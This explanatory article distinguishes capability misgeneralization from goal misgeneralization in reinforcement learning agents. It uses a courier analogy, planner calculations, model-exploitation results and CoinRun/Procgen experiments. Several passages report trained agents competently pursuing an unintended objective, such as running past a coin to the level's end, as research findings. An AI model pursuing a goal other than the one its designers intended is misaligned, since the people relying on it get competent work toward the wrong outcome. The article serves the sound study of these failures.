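# Capability misgeneralization: when an agent keeps its goal but its means stop working

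## What is capability misgeneralization?

Capability misgeneralization is a way trained artificial agents fail in unfamiliar situations. In training, the agent learns to bring about some outcome reliably. When its surroundings change, it still has the same goal, but the actions it learned no longer achieve it. AI safety researchers usually discuss this failure alongside goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in the new surroundings but pursues an outcome its designers did not intend. Both are failures of out-of-distribution generalization, which is the ability to perform well on data that differ systematically from the training data.

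Suppose a courier spends a year delivering parcels in one town, and the firm pays for each parcel that reaches the right door. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the courier would be the *agent*, the one who observes and acts. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes, such as turning left at a junction because of the address on a parcel. In an artificial agent, the policy is usually a neural network. The payment is the *reward*, a number that depends on what the agent does. Training adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent meets while it learns and how often each occurs. For the courier, it is a year of that town's streets, traffic and addresses.

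Now the council closes a bridge and reverses two one-way streets. The difference between the old situations and the new ones is a *distribution shift*, and the new ones are *out of distribution*. The courier follows the map and ends up at a barrier. The courier still wants to deliver the parcels, so the *intended goal*, the outcome the firm hired the courier to bring about, is unchanged. But one of the courier's *means-end beliefs*, which are learned beliefs about which actions bring about which outcomes, is now false, because the road no longer leads to the customer's door. An artificial agent can hold such beliefs explicitly, in a *transition model* that predicts the next state from the current state and action, or implicitly, in the weights of a network that only outputs each turn.

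Another courier could fail the same customers for a different reason. Suppose every address during the year was in the north of the town, and the courier learned to drive north. Once orders come in from all over town, this courier still reaches the northern edge quickly and safely, but the parcels stay in the van. This is goal misgeneralization, and it can happen even though the firm rewarded exactly the right thing. According to CeSIA's *Goal Misgeneralization*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, reward signals only raise or lower the probability of behaviours. The trained agent may end up pursuing some feature that merely coincided with reward.

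### How the distinction arose

The idea that an agent can mean well and still fail predates the current terms for it. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared an AI system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misread an instruction, or may not know enough about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect. Christiano still calls the assistant aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Teaching the assistant more would improve their work without making them more aligned. The courier at the barrier fits this description well, though Christiano's definition does not involve training or changed surroundings.

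Engineers commonly treat robustness as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working when conditions change. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", so that a system can be robust on one and fragile on the other. The note grew out of joint work on "mesa-optimisers", trained models that themselves search for ways to reach some objective. Such a model may score well in training but badly in a new setting, either because it "simply breaks" or because it competently achieves an objective other than the one training selected for. More robustness is therefore not always an improvement, since designers might prefer a system with the wrong objective to be less capable of achieving it.

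Mikulik admitted that adding the second axis makes robustness harder to measure. With one axis, the obvious measure is the drop in performance on the training objective between old and new conditions, but nobody had a comparable measure for each of the two axes. A reader of the note suggested one for capabilities: infer from the agent's behaviour in the new setting which reward it seems to pursue, train a fresh system until it does equally well by that reward, and count the training steps. This would let researchers compare systems, but the result depends on inferring the reward correctly, and it is easy to mistake a wrong belief for a wrong goal.

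Evan Hubinger named the two axes in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). Both definitions rely on the "behavioral objective", roughly the goal that an ideal observer with unlimited data would infer from the agent's behavior. An agent has objective robustness if pursuing that goal perfectly would not conflict badly with its training objective. It has capability robustness if it "performs well on its behavioral objective even in deployment/off-distribution". This definition measures capability against the agent's own goal rather than the designers', so of the two couriers, only the one at the barrier falls short.

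At least one reader of Hubinger's post found its definition of capability robustness hard to apply. The reader imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system, and could not tell in what sense the researcher lacks capability robustness. A natural answer is that the researcher has a false belief about what the work will produce. But the definition refers only to performing "well", not to beliefs, and the reader objected that "well" was unclear.

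The current terms became established in 2022. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal. An earlier version of the paper used the phrase "objective robustness failure". Langosco and colleagues adopted "goal misgeneralization" from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) then listed capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization as the two ways a policy that behaves well in training can fail outside it.

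Research under these names has since focused mostly on goal misgeneralization. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents through more than 100 pipelines and tested each on over 250 out-of-distribution environments, to predict which goals the agents would pursue in those environments. Such papers tend to treat capability misgeneralization as something to rule out, which may be why its definition has received so little attention.

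### A broad sense and a narrow one

In the broad sense, capability misgeneralization is incompetent behaviour out of distribution, whether or not anyone can still attribute a goal to the agent. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that "fails to do anything sensible at test time", Shah and colleagues a model that "breaks" or "acts randomly", and Ngo and colleagues a policy that "acts incompetently out-of-distribution". None of these descriptions requires the agent to still be pursuing something, so an agent that spins on the spot qualifies. On this reading, so does an image classifier that mislabels a doctored photograph of a panda, an example raised under Mikulik's note of a capability failure in a system with no internal search for an objective.

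But the same papers also hint at a more specific idea. Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function". This differs from doing nothing sensible, because an agent can misunderstand the dynamics and still act sensibly given that misunderstanding, as the courier at the barrier does in the town.

Ngo and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans using two models. A learned transition model, *p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)*, gives the probability of the next state after a given state and action. A *reward model*, *p(rₜ | sₜ)*, estimates how good a state is. The agent uses the transition model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, scores the result with the reward model, and picks the plan with the best score. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization.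 But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong thing. In this example, a capability failure is a fault in the transition model, and the reward model, which holds the goal, may still work correctly.

The clearest statement of the idea comes from machine ethics, under a different name. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) divide an artificial agent's reasoning into a part that deals with what it ought to do and a part that deals with facts and beliefs, and they sort its mistakes accordingly. "Mistakes of Intention" concern goals and limits. "Instrumental Mistakes" concern the world, and arise from such things as false beliefs or a poor grasp of what actions lead to. An agent can make instrumental mistakes even if its surroundings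 never change. Capability misgeneralization in the narrow sense occurs when the surroundings do change and the agent still pursues the intended goal, but through means-end beliefs that no longer hold.

How the narrow case fares under the formal definitions of *goal* misgeneralization is a good test of whether the field has a place for it. Langosco and colleagues start from a trajectory τ, the record of what a policy did, and weigh two explanations of it. Either an agent optimizing some reward function *R* produced the trajectory, or a "device" *d* did, a fixed rule with no aim behind it:

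*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_d *p*_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The η terms are prior weights on the possible reward functions and devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and *p*_agt(τ) is on average greater than *p*_dev(τ). The researchers tested this definition in a small grid world. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for their example of a capability failure, a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random everywhere else.

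The formula therefore separates purposeful behaviour from aimless behaviour, but the courier at the barrier is also purposeful and earns no reward. Langosco and colleagues add in their informal description that the agent must appear to optimize a *different* reward from the intended one. The formal definition lacks that condition, so under a literal reading the courier counts as a case of goal misgeneralization.

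Shah and colleagues noticed that this definition was too wide and added the condition that the model must be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the new setting. If it isn't, they call the result a capability generalization failure. Their provisional test of "capable" is whether someone could tune the model to do the task well, with a better prompt or a little further training, more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. The courier passes this test in the altered town, because handing over a new map takes a minute and deliveries then resume. The failure at the barrier is therefore not a capability generalization failure. It isn't goal misgeneralization either, unless we credit the courier with the goal of visiting closed bridges, so the case fits neither category. Shah and colleagues say they hope for better definitions of capability, and classifying this case requires one.

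The newest formal treatment, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), separates goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization more strictly. In its definition of goal misgeneralization, the agent acts optimally for the training objective on every training distribution, but on the new distributions it acts optimally for some other objective and does very badly by the original one. The failure is then "not just a capability failure". The paper also distinguishes a causal model of the environment as it really is from one of the environment as the agent represents it. Its definition of honesty requires both models, but they also suit the narrow sense of capability misgeneralization very well, since there the objective stays fixed while the agent's model diverges from the true one.

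One of their examples is almost a case of this. A weather-reporting system receives readings from a station whose wind gauge is stuck at "no wind". A robustly capable system would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. A system that still aimed at correct answers but kept trusting the gauge would show capability misgeneralization in the narrow sense.

### Four combinations

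Whether the goal survives and whether the means still work are separate questions, which gives four possible outcomes after a distribution shift.

| | Means still work | Means fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended goal kept** | Successful generalization: the courier finds another bridge and delivers. | Capability misgeneralization, narrow sense: the courier makes for the right doors by roads that no longer lead there. |
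| **Intended goal lost** | Goal misgeneralization: the courier drives north expertly and delivers nothing. | Both have failed: the courier tries to drive north and cannot manage even that, or wanders about to no purpose. |

The broad sense covers the whole right-hand column. CeSIA gives the same four possibilities for an agent whose task is to reach a coin in a platform game. In CeSIA's version, the top right cell describes an agent that tries to get the coin but is very bad at avoiding obstacles.

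Real systems do not always fit these categories neatly. In the discussion of Mikulik's note, one commenter's clearest example of a capability failure was a robot that searches for a plan and does badly in a new domain because the search is too hard for its algorithm. Engineers wrote its reward function by hand, so there is little doubt about its goal. Its model of the world may also be accurate, but it lacks the computation to use it. The robot belongs in the top right cell. Its failure differs from the courier's, which comes from a false belief.

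*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose and evaluate their own targets. A false belief that a target is within reach affects both how well such an agent can pursue its targets and which ones it favours. A newsletter opinion posted under *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* is more sceptical. Its writer expects performance to rise smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, and sees no clear divide between robustness of capabilities and robustness of goals. That prediction could be right about overall scores and the two kinds of failure could still be distinct, because the repair depends on whether the agent's model of the world or its goal is wrong.

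### What each sense requires as evidence

From here on, "capability misgeneralization" without a qualifier has the narrow sense, which requires stronger evidence. In the broad sense, a low score and visibly clumsy behaviour are enough. Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They captioned this example "Capability misgeneralization", and it meets the broad definition. It may not meet the narrow one, because an agent might get stuck there whether it was still steering for its targets through the reversed view or no longer steering for anything.

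To establish capability misgeneralization in the narrow sense, an experimenter needs positive evidence that the goal has survived. It would help to find, for instance, that the agent succeeds again as soon as it receives correct information about the changed part of the world, or that it redirects its failing efforts whenever the target moves. Researchers studying goal misgeneralization already make a similar check for surviving skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does not treat low scores alone as proof of a wrong goal. It also reports how the same agents perform on levels where the intended goal and its stand-in call for the same behaviour, and how well they do by the stand-in, to check that they still have enough skill to pursue it. None of the broad definitions of capability misgeneralization requires the corresponding check for a surviving goal.

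## How does an agent with the right goal choose the wrong means?

The failure is easiest to follow in an agent that plans, because such an agent keeps its goal and its means-end beliefs in separate components. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with PlaNet, a 2018 agent. Besides a transition model and a reward model, it has a third learned model that estimates the current state of the world from the agent's observations. Before acting, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards of each, and then tries variations on the sequences that scored well. An agent of this kind is looking for

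plan = argmax over (a₀, …, a_{H−1}) of E_p̂ [ r̂(s₁) + r̂(s₂) + … + r̂(s_H) ]

Here H is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, p̂ is the learned transition model and r̂ is the learned reward model. E_p̂ is the average over the futures that p̂ predicts, and "argmax" picks the action sequence with the highest average. The true transition probabilities do not appear in the formula, so the planner can choose a plan that fails in the world.

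### The courier's arithmetic

Suppose the courier plans in this way. A delivery is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. The bridge route takes 4 steps, and in training the bridge was open 99% of the time. The road takes 9 steps and is always open. If the bridge turns out to be closed, the courier has spent 4 steps and the parcel stays in the van. After a year of trips the transition model has the 99% right, and the agent expects

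bridge: 0.99 × 10 − 4 = 5.9

road: 1.00 × 10 − 9 = 1

The agent correctly takes the bridge. Then conditions change and the bridge is open only 10% of the time. A trip by the bridge is now worth 0.10 × 10 − 4 = −3 on average, but the transition model still contains the old probability.

| Route | Value the agent predicts | True value before the shift | True value after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
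| Bridge | 5.9 | 5.9 | −3 |
| Road | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore keeps driving to the bridge and loses 4 points per trip compared with the road. Correcting the transition model fixes this immediately, since the agent then compares −3 for the bridge with 1 for the road. The correction doesn't have to be accurate, because any estimate below 50% makes the agent take the road.

Changing the reward model does not help in the same way. If a delivery is worth 20 points, the agent predicts 15.8 for the bridge and 11 for the road, so it still chooses the bridge. Its remaining 1% doubt about the bridge outweighs the road's five extra steps only if a delivery is worth more than 500 steps, and a courier with that reward model would accept absurdly long trips to deliver any parcel. A large penalty for using the bridge would also work, but the courier would then avoid the bridge after it reopened.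 Both changes make the agent choose the right route by giving it a goal that the firm does not have.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes an exception, in planners whose transition model is permanently flawed. Even a perfect reward function could lead such a planner to catastrophic plans, because the planner applied it to states that the model predicted but the real environment would not have produced. Training the reward model on the flawed model's own predictions could restore good planning. In the courier example, the reward model would score a predicted arrival over the bridge at 1 point, since only one in ten such arrivals would really happen, and the agent would then choose the road. But the reward model would no longer record what a delivery is worth, because it would be compensating for an error about the bridge.

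### The same repair with a wrong goal

Suppose the reward model is also wrong. It gives 10 points for reaching the north bank, whatever the address on the parcel, and today's customer lives in the south. With the outdated transition model, the courier usually gets stuck at the bridge, and the firm wastes 4 steps. With the corrected model, the courier takes the road to the north bank, and the firm wastes 9 steps. Ngo and colleagues warn that a better transition model can make matters worse in this way, though it doesn't always. If the corrected model had included a two-step shortcut to the north bank, the firm would have wasted fewer steps than before.

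An experiment in *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) allows a rough check. A planner controlled a simulated robot arm whose task was to open a drawer. It proposed 256 action sequences, scored them, and executed an average weighted towards the highest-scoring ones. Some runs scored the sequences with the true reward, and others with a reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of clips. Most runs used the simulator itself as the transition model, so every prediction about the drawer was exact, and some used a learned one. The table shows the true return when the planner put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring sequences.

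| | Exact transition model | Learned transition model |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 1,090 | 1,013 |
| **Learned reward model** | 504 | 650 |

Exact predictions gave the better result with the true reward but the worse result with the flawed reward model. This fits the argument, but it is weak evidence, since each figure averages only 10 to 20 runs and the experiment had a different purpose. In a second task, with a simulated running robot, exact predictions made almost no difference under the flawed reward model (262 against 255).

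In the same study, a faulty reward model kept a robot arm from opening a drawer. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips by hand to train the model, and their stated preferences matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Yet when the planner searched hard for actions that the model scored highly, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In one recorded episode, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. The robot's transition model was exact, although an observer would probably guess that the robot had misjudged the distance.

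### Where means can fail

An agent with the right goal may fail to reach it because its transition model is false. It may also misperceive its situation, fail to find a good plan, or carry out its plan badly.

When perception fails, the agent plans from the wrong starting point. The courier knows that nobody can cross a closed bridge, but fog hides the barrier. The transition model may be entirely correct, and the plan would have worked in the situation the agent thought it was in.

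Search can fail even when the agent perceives and predicts correctly. If the courier has the corrected 10% figure but looks only four steps ahead, the bridge is worth −3. The road appears to be worth −4 because the delivery at step nine is beyond its horizon, so the courier still chooses the bridge. Bakshi and Bose found this failure in a simulated one-legged robot that had the true reward and an exact transition model but planned only 20 steps ahead. Searching harder lowered its return from 575 to 396, because the hops that looked best over 20 steps often led to a fall later.

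The search may also consider impossible plans. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied agents that generate intermediate targets and then plan a path through them. In their test game, an agent must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can never put either item down. An agent that already holds both may still generate a target in which it holds neither, and plan to reach it. Most such planners treat every target they generate as reachable. Zhao and colleagues added a component that learns how many steps each target would take and rejects the unreachable ones, and the agents then made considerably fewer of these plans.

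Finally, the agent may choose the right plan but fail to carry it out, as when worn tyres carry the courier's van past the turning. Whether this is a separate kind of fault depends on what counts as an action. It is separate if the action is "turn left", because the courier chose correctly and failed to do it. But if the action is "turn the wheel by thirty degrees", the courier has a false belief about what that does, so the fault is in the transition model.

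Strictly speaking, only the fault in the transition model is a false means-end belief. But any of the four faults can stop a courier who wants to deliver the parcel from delivering it, and a better transition model would fix only one of them.

### How small errors add up

The courier's model was badly wrong about one bridge. A model can also be slightly wrong everywhere, and a result called the *simulation lemma* bounds the harm this can do. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved the original version without exact constants, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the constants.

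Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent follows some fixed policy for H steps. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward of any state. Let ε_T be the largest gap between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, added up over all possible next states. If V is the true value of the policy and V̂ the value the model predicts, then

|V − V̂| ≤ H ε_R + ε_T H(H − 1)/4

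If a model predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state at every step, its ε_T is 0.02, because the sum counts both the state that receives too much probability and the state that receives too little. Over 10 steps, its prediction of the total reward can be off by at most 0.45 points out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the limit is 49.5 out of 100, which is more than 100 times as large even though the horizon is only 10 times as long.

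A mistake about where the agent ends up affects every later step. A 1% error at the first step puts 1% of all the remaining rewards at risk, a 1% error at the second step puts 1% of slightly fewer rewards at risk, and so on. An error in a reward estimate affects only that step, so if the model's estimate of every reward is off by 0.01 points, the total error after 100 steps is at most 1 point.

For long horizons, the formula's limit is too high because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and true state distributions overlap. In the example, at least 99% of the overlap remains after each step, so the overlap after t steps is at least 0.99ᵗ, and the limit at 100 steps falls from 49.5 to 36.6.

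The paper also derives a limit on the loss of an agent that uses the model to choose its policy. The agent can overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one, so its loss is at most the sum of the two errors. The courier overrates the bridge by 8.9 points and is right about the road, so its loss of 4 is well within the limit of 8.9.

The lemma explains why many agents plan only a few steps ahead with a learned model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions rollouts of fewer than 10 steps and gives the quadratic growth as the reason. But the lemma guarantees little after a distribution shift, because ε_T is the error in the worst state, and after the shift the courier's model has 89% of the probability in the wrong place at the bridge. The survey also gives a version that uses the average error on the training data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs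 from the one that collected the data. That version accounts for changes in the agent's behaviour but not for changes in the environment, such as the bridge closure.

### Why planners favour plans they overrate

The lemma applies to any policy, however the agent came by it. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner picks its plan for its high predicted value. Suppose 100 routes are all really worth 1 point, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically about 2 points either way. The best-looking route will have a predicted value of about 6, compared with about 4 if there were only 10 routes. Searching more routes raises the predicted value of the chosen route, but its real value is still 1.

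Researchers call this *model exploitation*, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel et al., 2018) calls it "planner overfitting". "Exploitation" may suggest intent, but a planner can exploit its model's errors just by selecting plans with high predicted rewards. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) compares this to players using bugs to finish a difficult video game, except that here the bugs exist only in the agent's model of the game. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter et al., 2021) reports an example from a task where a robot must swing a ball into a cup. The planner commonly tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup, which the learned model allowed.

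Besides random error, an agent can choose the wrong means because its own search causes a distribution shift, even when the world has not changed. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), a planner often proposes action sequences unlike any in the training data. These take the world model into states that were rare or absent in training, where its errors are largest.

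*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Tian and colleagues tested published world models, which are learned models that predict how camera images will change. In one task, an agent had to go through a door in a wall to reach the position shown in a goal picture. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted endings were closest to the goal, and sampled again around those, for 30 rounds. The researchers executed the current plan after every round. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30, and to 28% when the search ran for 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking throughout.

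The cause was an error in the training data, where the recorded positions moved only half as far as the agent did in the pictures. The model therefore learned to underestimate by half how far an action changes the position, and the search chose plans that relied on this error. Further training on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. In a smaller test, the same amount of further training on the uncorrected data raised it only to 42%. As in the courier example, correcting the model's predictions of what actions do solved much of the problem without changing the goal picture or the search.

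Not every planner has the problem. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven failed 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The other six failed at most 8%. Frequent replanning also helps. When the agent on the wall task could stop after 10 rounds and make a second plan, it succeeded 88% of the time. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns when an agent had to swing up a two-part pendulum, and suggests a short horizon and replanning at every step as the likely reasons.

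A theoretical result suggests that designers can limit exploitation but rarely rule it out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if it reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, π and π′, so that π is better in the true environment but π′ is better according to the model. The courier's model does this, with the road as π and the bridge as π′. The paper proves that if an agent can vary its policy continuously, any model that does not rank all policies exactly as the true environment does will reverse at least one pair, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good.

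The reversal may be too small to matter, so they also calculate how far ahead an agent can safely plan if its designers tolerate small reversals. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step, each step earns at most 1 point, and the designers tolerate a reversal of up to 1 point, the effective horizon is 11 steps.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that for every such reversal, some wrong reward function would misrank the same two policies in the same way, even with a perfect transition model. For example, a courier who simply liked bridges would make the same choice as this one.

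### Habits without a model

Many trained agents have only a network that outputs each action, with no transition model to correct. The courier's network has learned to turn left at the junction by the river. Its means-end belief, that turning left leads to the customer, is implicit in this habit. Researchers disagree about how often such networks also learn something like a model internally.

Some agents of this type store only the average return from each option so far. For the courier, these averages would be 5.9 for the bridge and 1 for the road. The planner calculated the same numbers from the chance that the bridge is open, the value of a delivery and the cost of the steps, so it can change any one of these inputs and recalculate. The inputs can't be recovered from the stored average, since 5.9 fits a 99% chance of a delivery worth 10 and a certain delivery worth 9.9 equally well.

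This courier therefore can't directly use the news that the bridge has closed. Its number for the bridge falls only as bad trips accumulate, and doesn't fall at all once training has ended. The habit can still depend on circumstances that varied in training. If the courier could see the barrier from the junction on the few days when the bridge was closed, the network may have learned to turn right whenever the barrier is down. In that case, it will cope well with a bridge that is closed nine days in ten. If the barrier can't be seen from the junction, the courier will keep turning left.

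Habits can also come from a faulty model. *RENEW* (2026) explains that some agents practise on experience simulated by a learned transition model because this takes far less contact with the real environment. A policy trained this way can learn the model's errors. Zhao and colleagues warn that when the simulated experience contains impossible states, the values an agent learns from it can become badly unstable. Correcting the model afterwards does not correct the habit, so the policy needs further training.

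## What has been observed in procedurally generated environments?

Most of the agents in these experiments are model-free, so they have no transition model that researchers could inspect. Researchers therefore have to infer what went wrong from how the agent behaves in many new situations, which procedurally generated games can easily provide.

### How many levels an agent needs

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 small video games. An algorithm builds each level from a number called a seed, and sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies and objects appear. The same seed always gives the same level, so experimenters can train an agent on some levels and test it on others it hasn't seen. In every game the agent sees a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels and has the same 15 actions.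 Levels of the same game share its rules and differ mostly in their arrangement.

The oldest of these games is CoinRun. The player starts at the far left and must get past saws, enemies and chasms to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on different numbers of CoinRun levels, for 256 million steps each, and compared their success on those levels with their success on new ones. With the deeper of their two networks, the agents collected the coin in these percentages of episodes:

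| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

An agent trained on 100 levels completed almost all of them but failed on a third of new levels. The gap closed only with several thousand training levels, and other games needed more. In a maze game where the agent saw only the cells around it, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those mazes and 87.5% of new ones. The two success rates became equal at about 128,000 training mazes.

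The Procgen experiments had similar results across all 16 games. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in a conventional video game. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

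These are capability failures in the broad sense. The new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels, but they are still unfamiliar to an agent trained on only 100. The scores can't show whether the failing agents were still pursuing the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent pursuing it would have died on the same saws as one that simply ran right.

### What a low score can hide

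*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes significant differences between training and test performance in every Procgen game for PPO, the standard training algorithm in this field. The usual test now involves training an agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with a player that presses buttons at random, a baseline that earlier work had mostly left out. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, random play earned 3.28 on new levels, so it found the coin in about a third of episodes. Agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps, a short training run, earned 5.72. In Heist, a game about finding keys to reach a locked-up gem, the agents earned 2.88 and random play 3.15, a difference well within the noise. Training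 for 25 million steps raised the agents' Heist score on the training levels to 6.94, about twice what random play earned there, but their score on new levels did not change and remained close to that of random play.

A low score may also result from how the experimenter selects the agent's actions. A policy usually gives each action a probability, and the experimenter can either draw an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a game about digging for diamonds, agents that drew their actions earned 5.93 on new levels, five times as much as random play. The same networks, with unchanged weights, earned 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, half as much as random play. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing move forever, whereas a random player would eventually escape by chance,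 though the experiments did not isolate this cause. An observer who saw only the second test would have concluded that the skill had failed to transfer, even though the agents still had most of it.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues set out to produce an agent that kept its skills in a new setting but not its intended goal. They trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which by the earlier figures is more than enough to learn to run and jump. In training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. For the test, they put the coin in a random reachable place and changed nothing else. The agent avoided hazards as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

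Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and about 100 million levels, and got the same result. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward, which suggests that it had been collecting visible coins only by bumping into them. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. Training on the larger set of levels had therefore preserved the agent's skill without correcting its goal, because the coin was in the same position throughout that set.

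Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the agent, instead of pursuing the coin, was heading for the wall or just heading right. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. PPO also trains a second output, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin (the wall) from the one that guided the agent's actions (moving right).

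This is good evidence that the intended goal was lost, though a trace of it may have remained. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the project, also reported signs inside a CoinRun network that it responded to coins in some way, but called the results inconclusive. The invisible-coin test by Shah and colleagues is evidence against such a trace.

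Other games, including one with keys and chests, gave similar results. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. They also report that the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but they were studying goals and did not pursue this.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents faced 276 different pairs of objects in mazes that were otherwise like those in training. The researchers used each agent's choices in some of the pairs to give every object a score for that agent. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so the agents' choices were far from erratic even out of distribution. But the walls and controls worked as they had in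 training, so the test did not challenge the agents' means of reaching the objects.

### Reading the CoinRun ablation

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it much less often in the test. A commenter on the 2021 post put the reduction at about threefold.

This fits a later theoretical result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which compares training for the highest average reward with training to minimise the worst-case *regret*, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible score. Approximately minimising the worst-case regret cannot produce an agent with the wrong goal, but approximately maximising the average can, because the levels that expose the wrong goal may be too rare to affect the average much. In grid-world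 experiments, methods that sought out high-regret levels were more robust than random sampling, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

The CoinRun ablation is one of the few experiments that report both kinds of failure, but the two rates are not comparable because Langosco and colleagues measured them on different levels. They counted a *failure of capability* when the agent died or got stuck on a training level and so reached neither the coin nor the end. They counted *goal misgeneralization* when the agent missed the coin and reached the end on a test level, where every coin was in a random place.

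Another difficulty is that a death on a training level shows only that the agent was imperfect to begin with. It isn't a generalization failure, because the agent is playing the kind of level it learned on.

The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more frequent as more coins were moved, and tentatively suggested that the agents had learned they needed to do something more complicated than run right but couldn't yet do it. If so, the extra variety had improved the agents' goal but made them less skilled at pursuing it, at least for a fixed amount of training.

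The way capability failures are counted could produce the same rise without any loss of skill. Suppose an agent dies on 5% of levels with the coin at the end and on 15% of levels with the coin elsewhere, perhaps because it has to make awkward jumps to reach it. The same agent's measured rate of capability failure would be 5% if no training levels have moved coins and 10% if half of them do.

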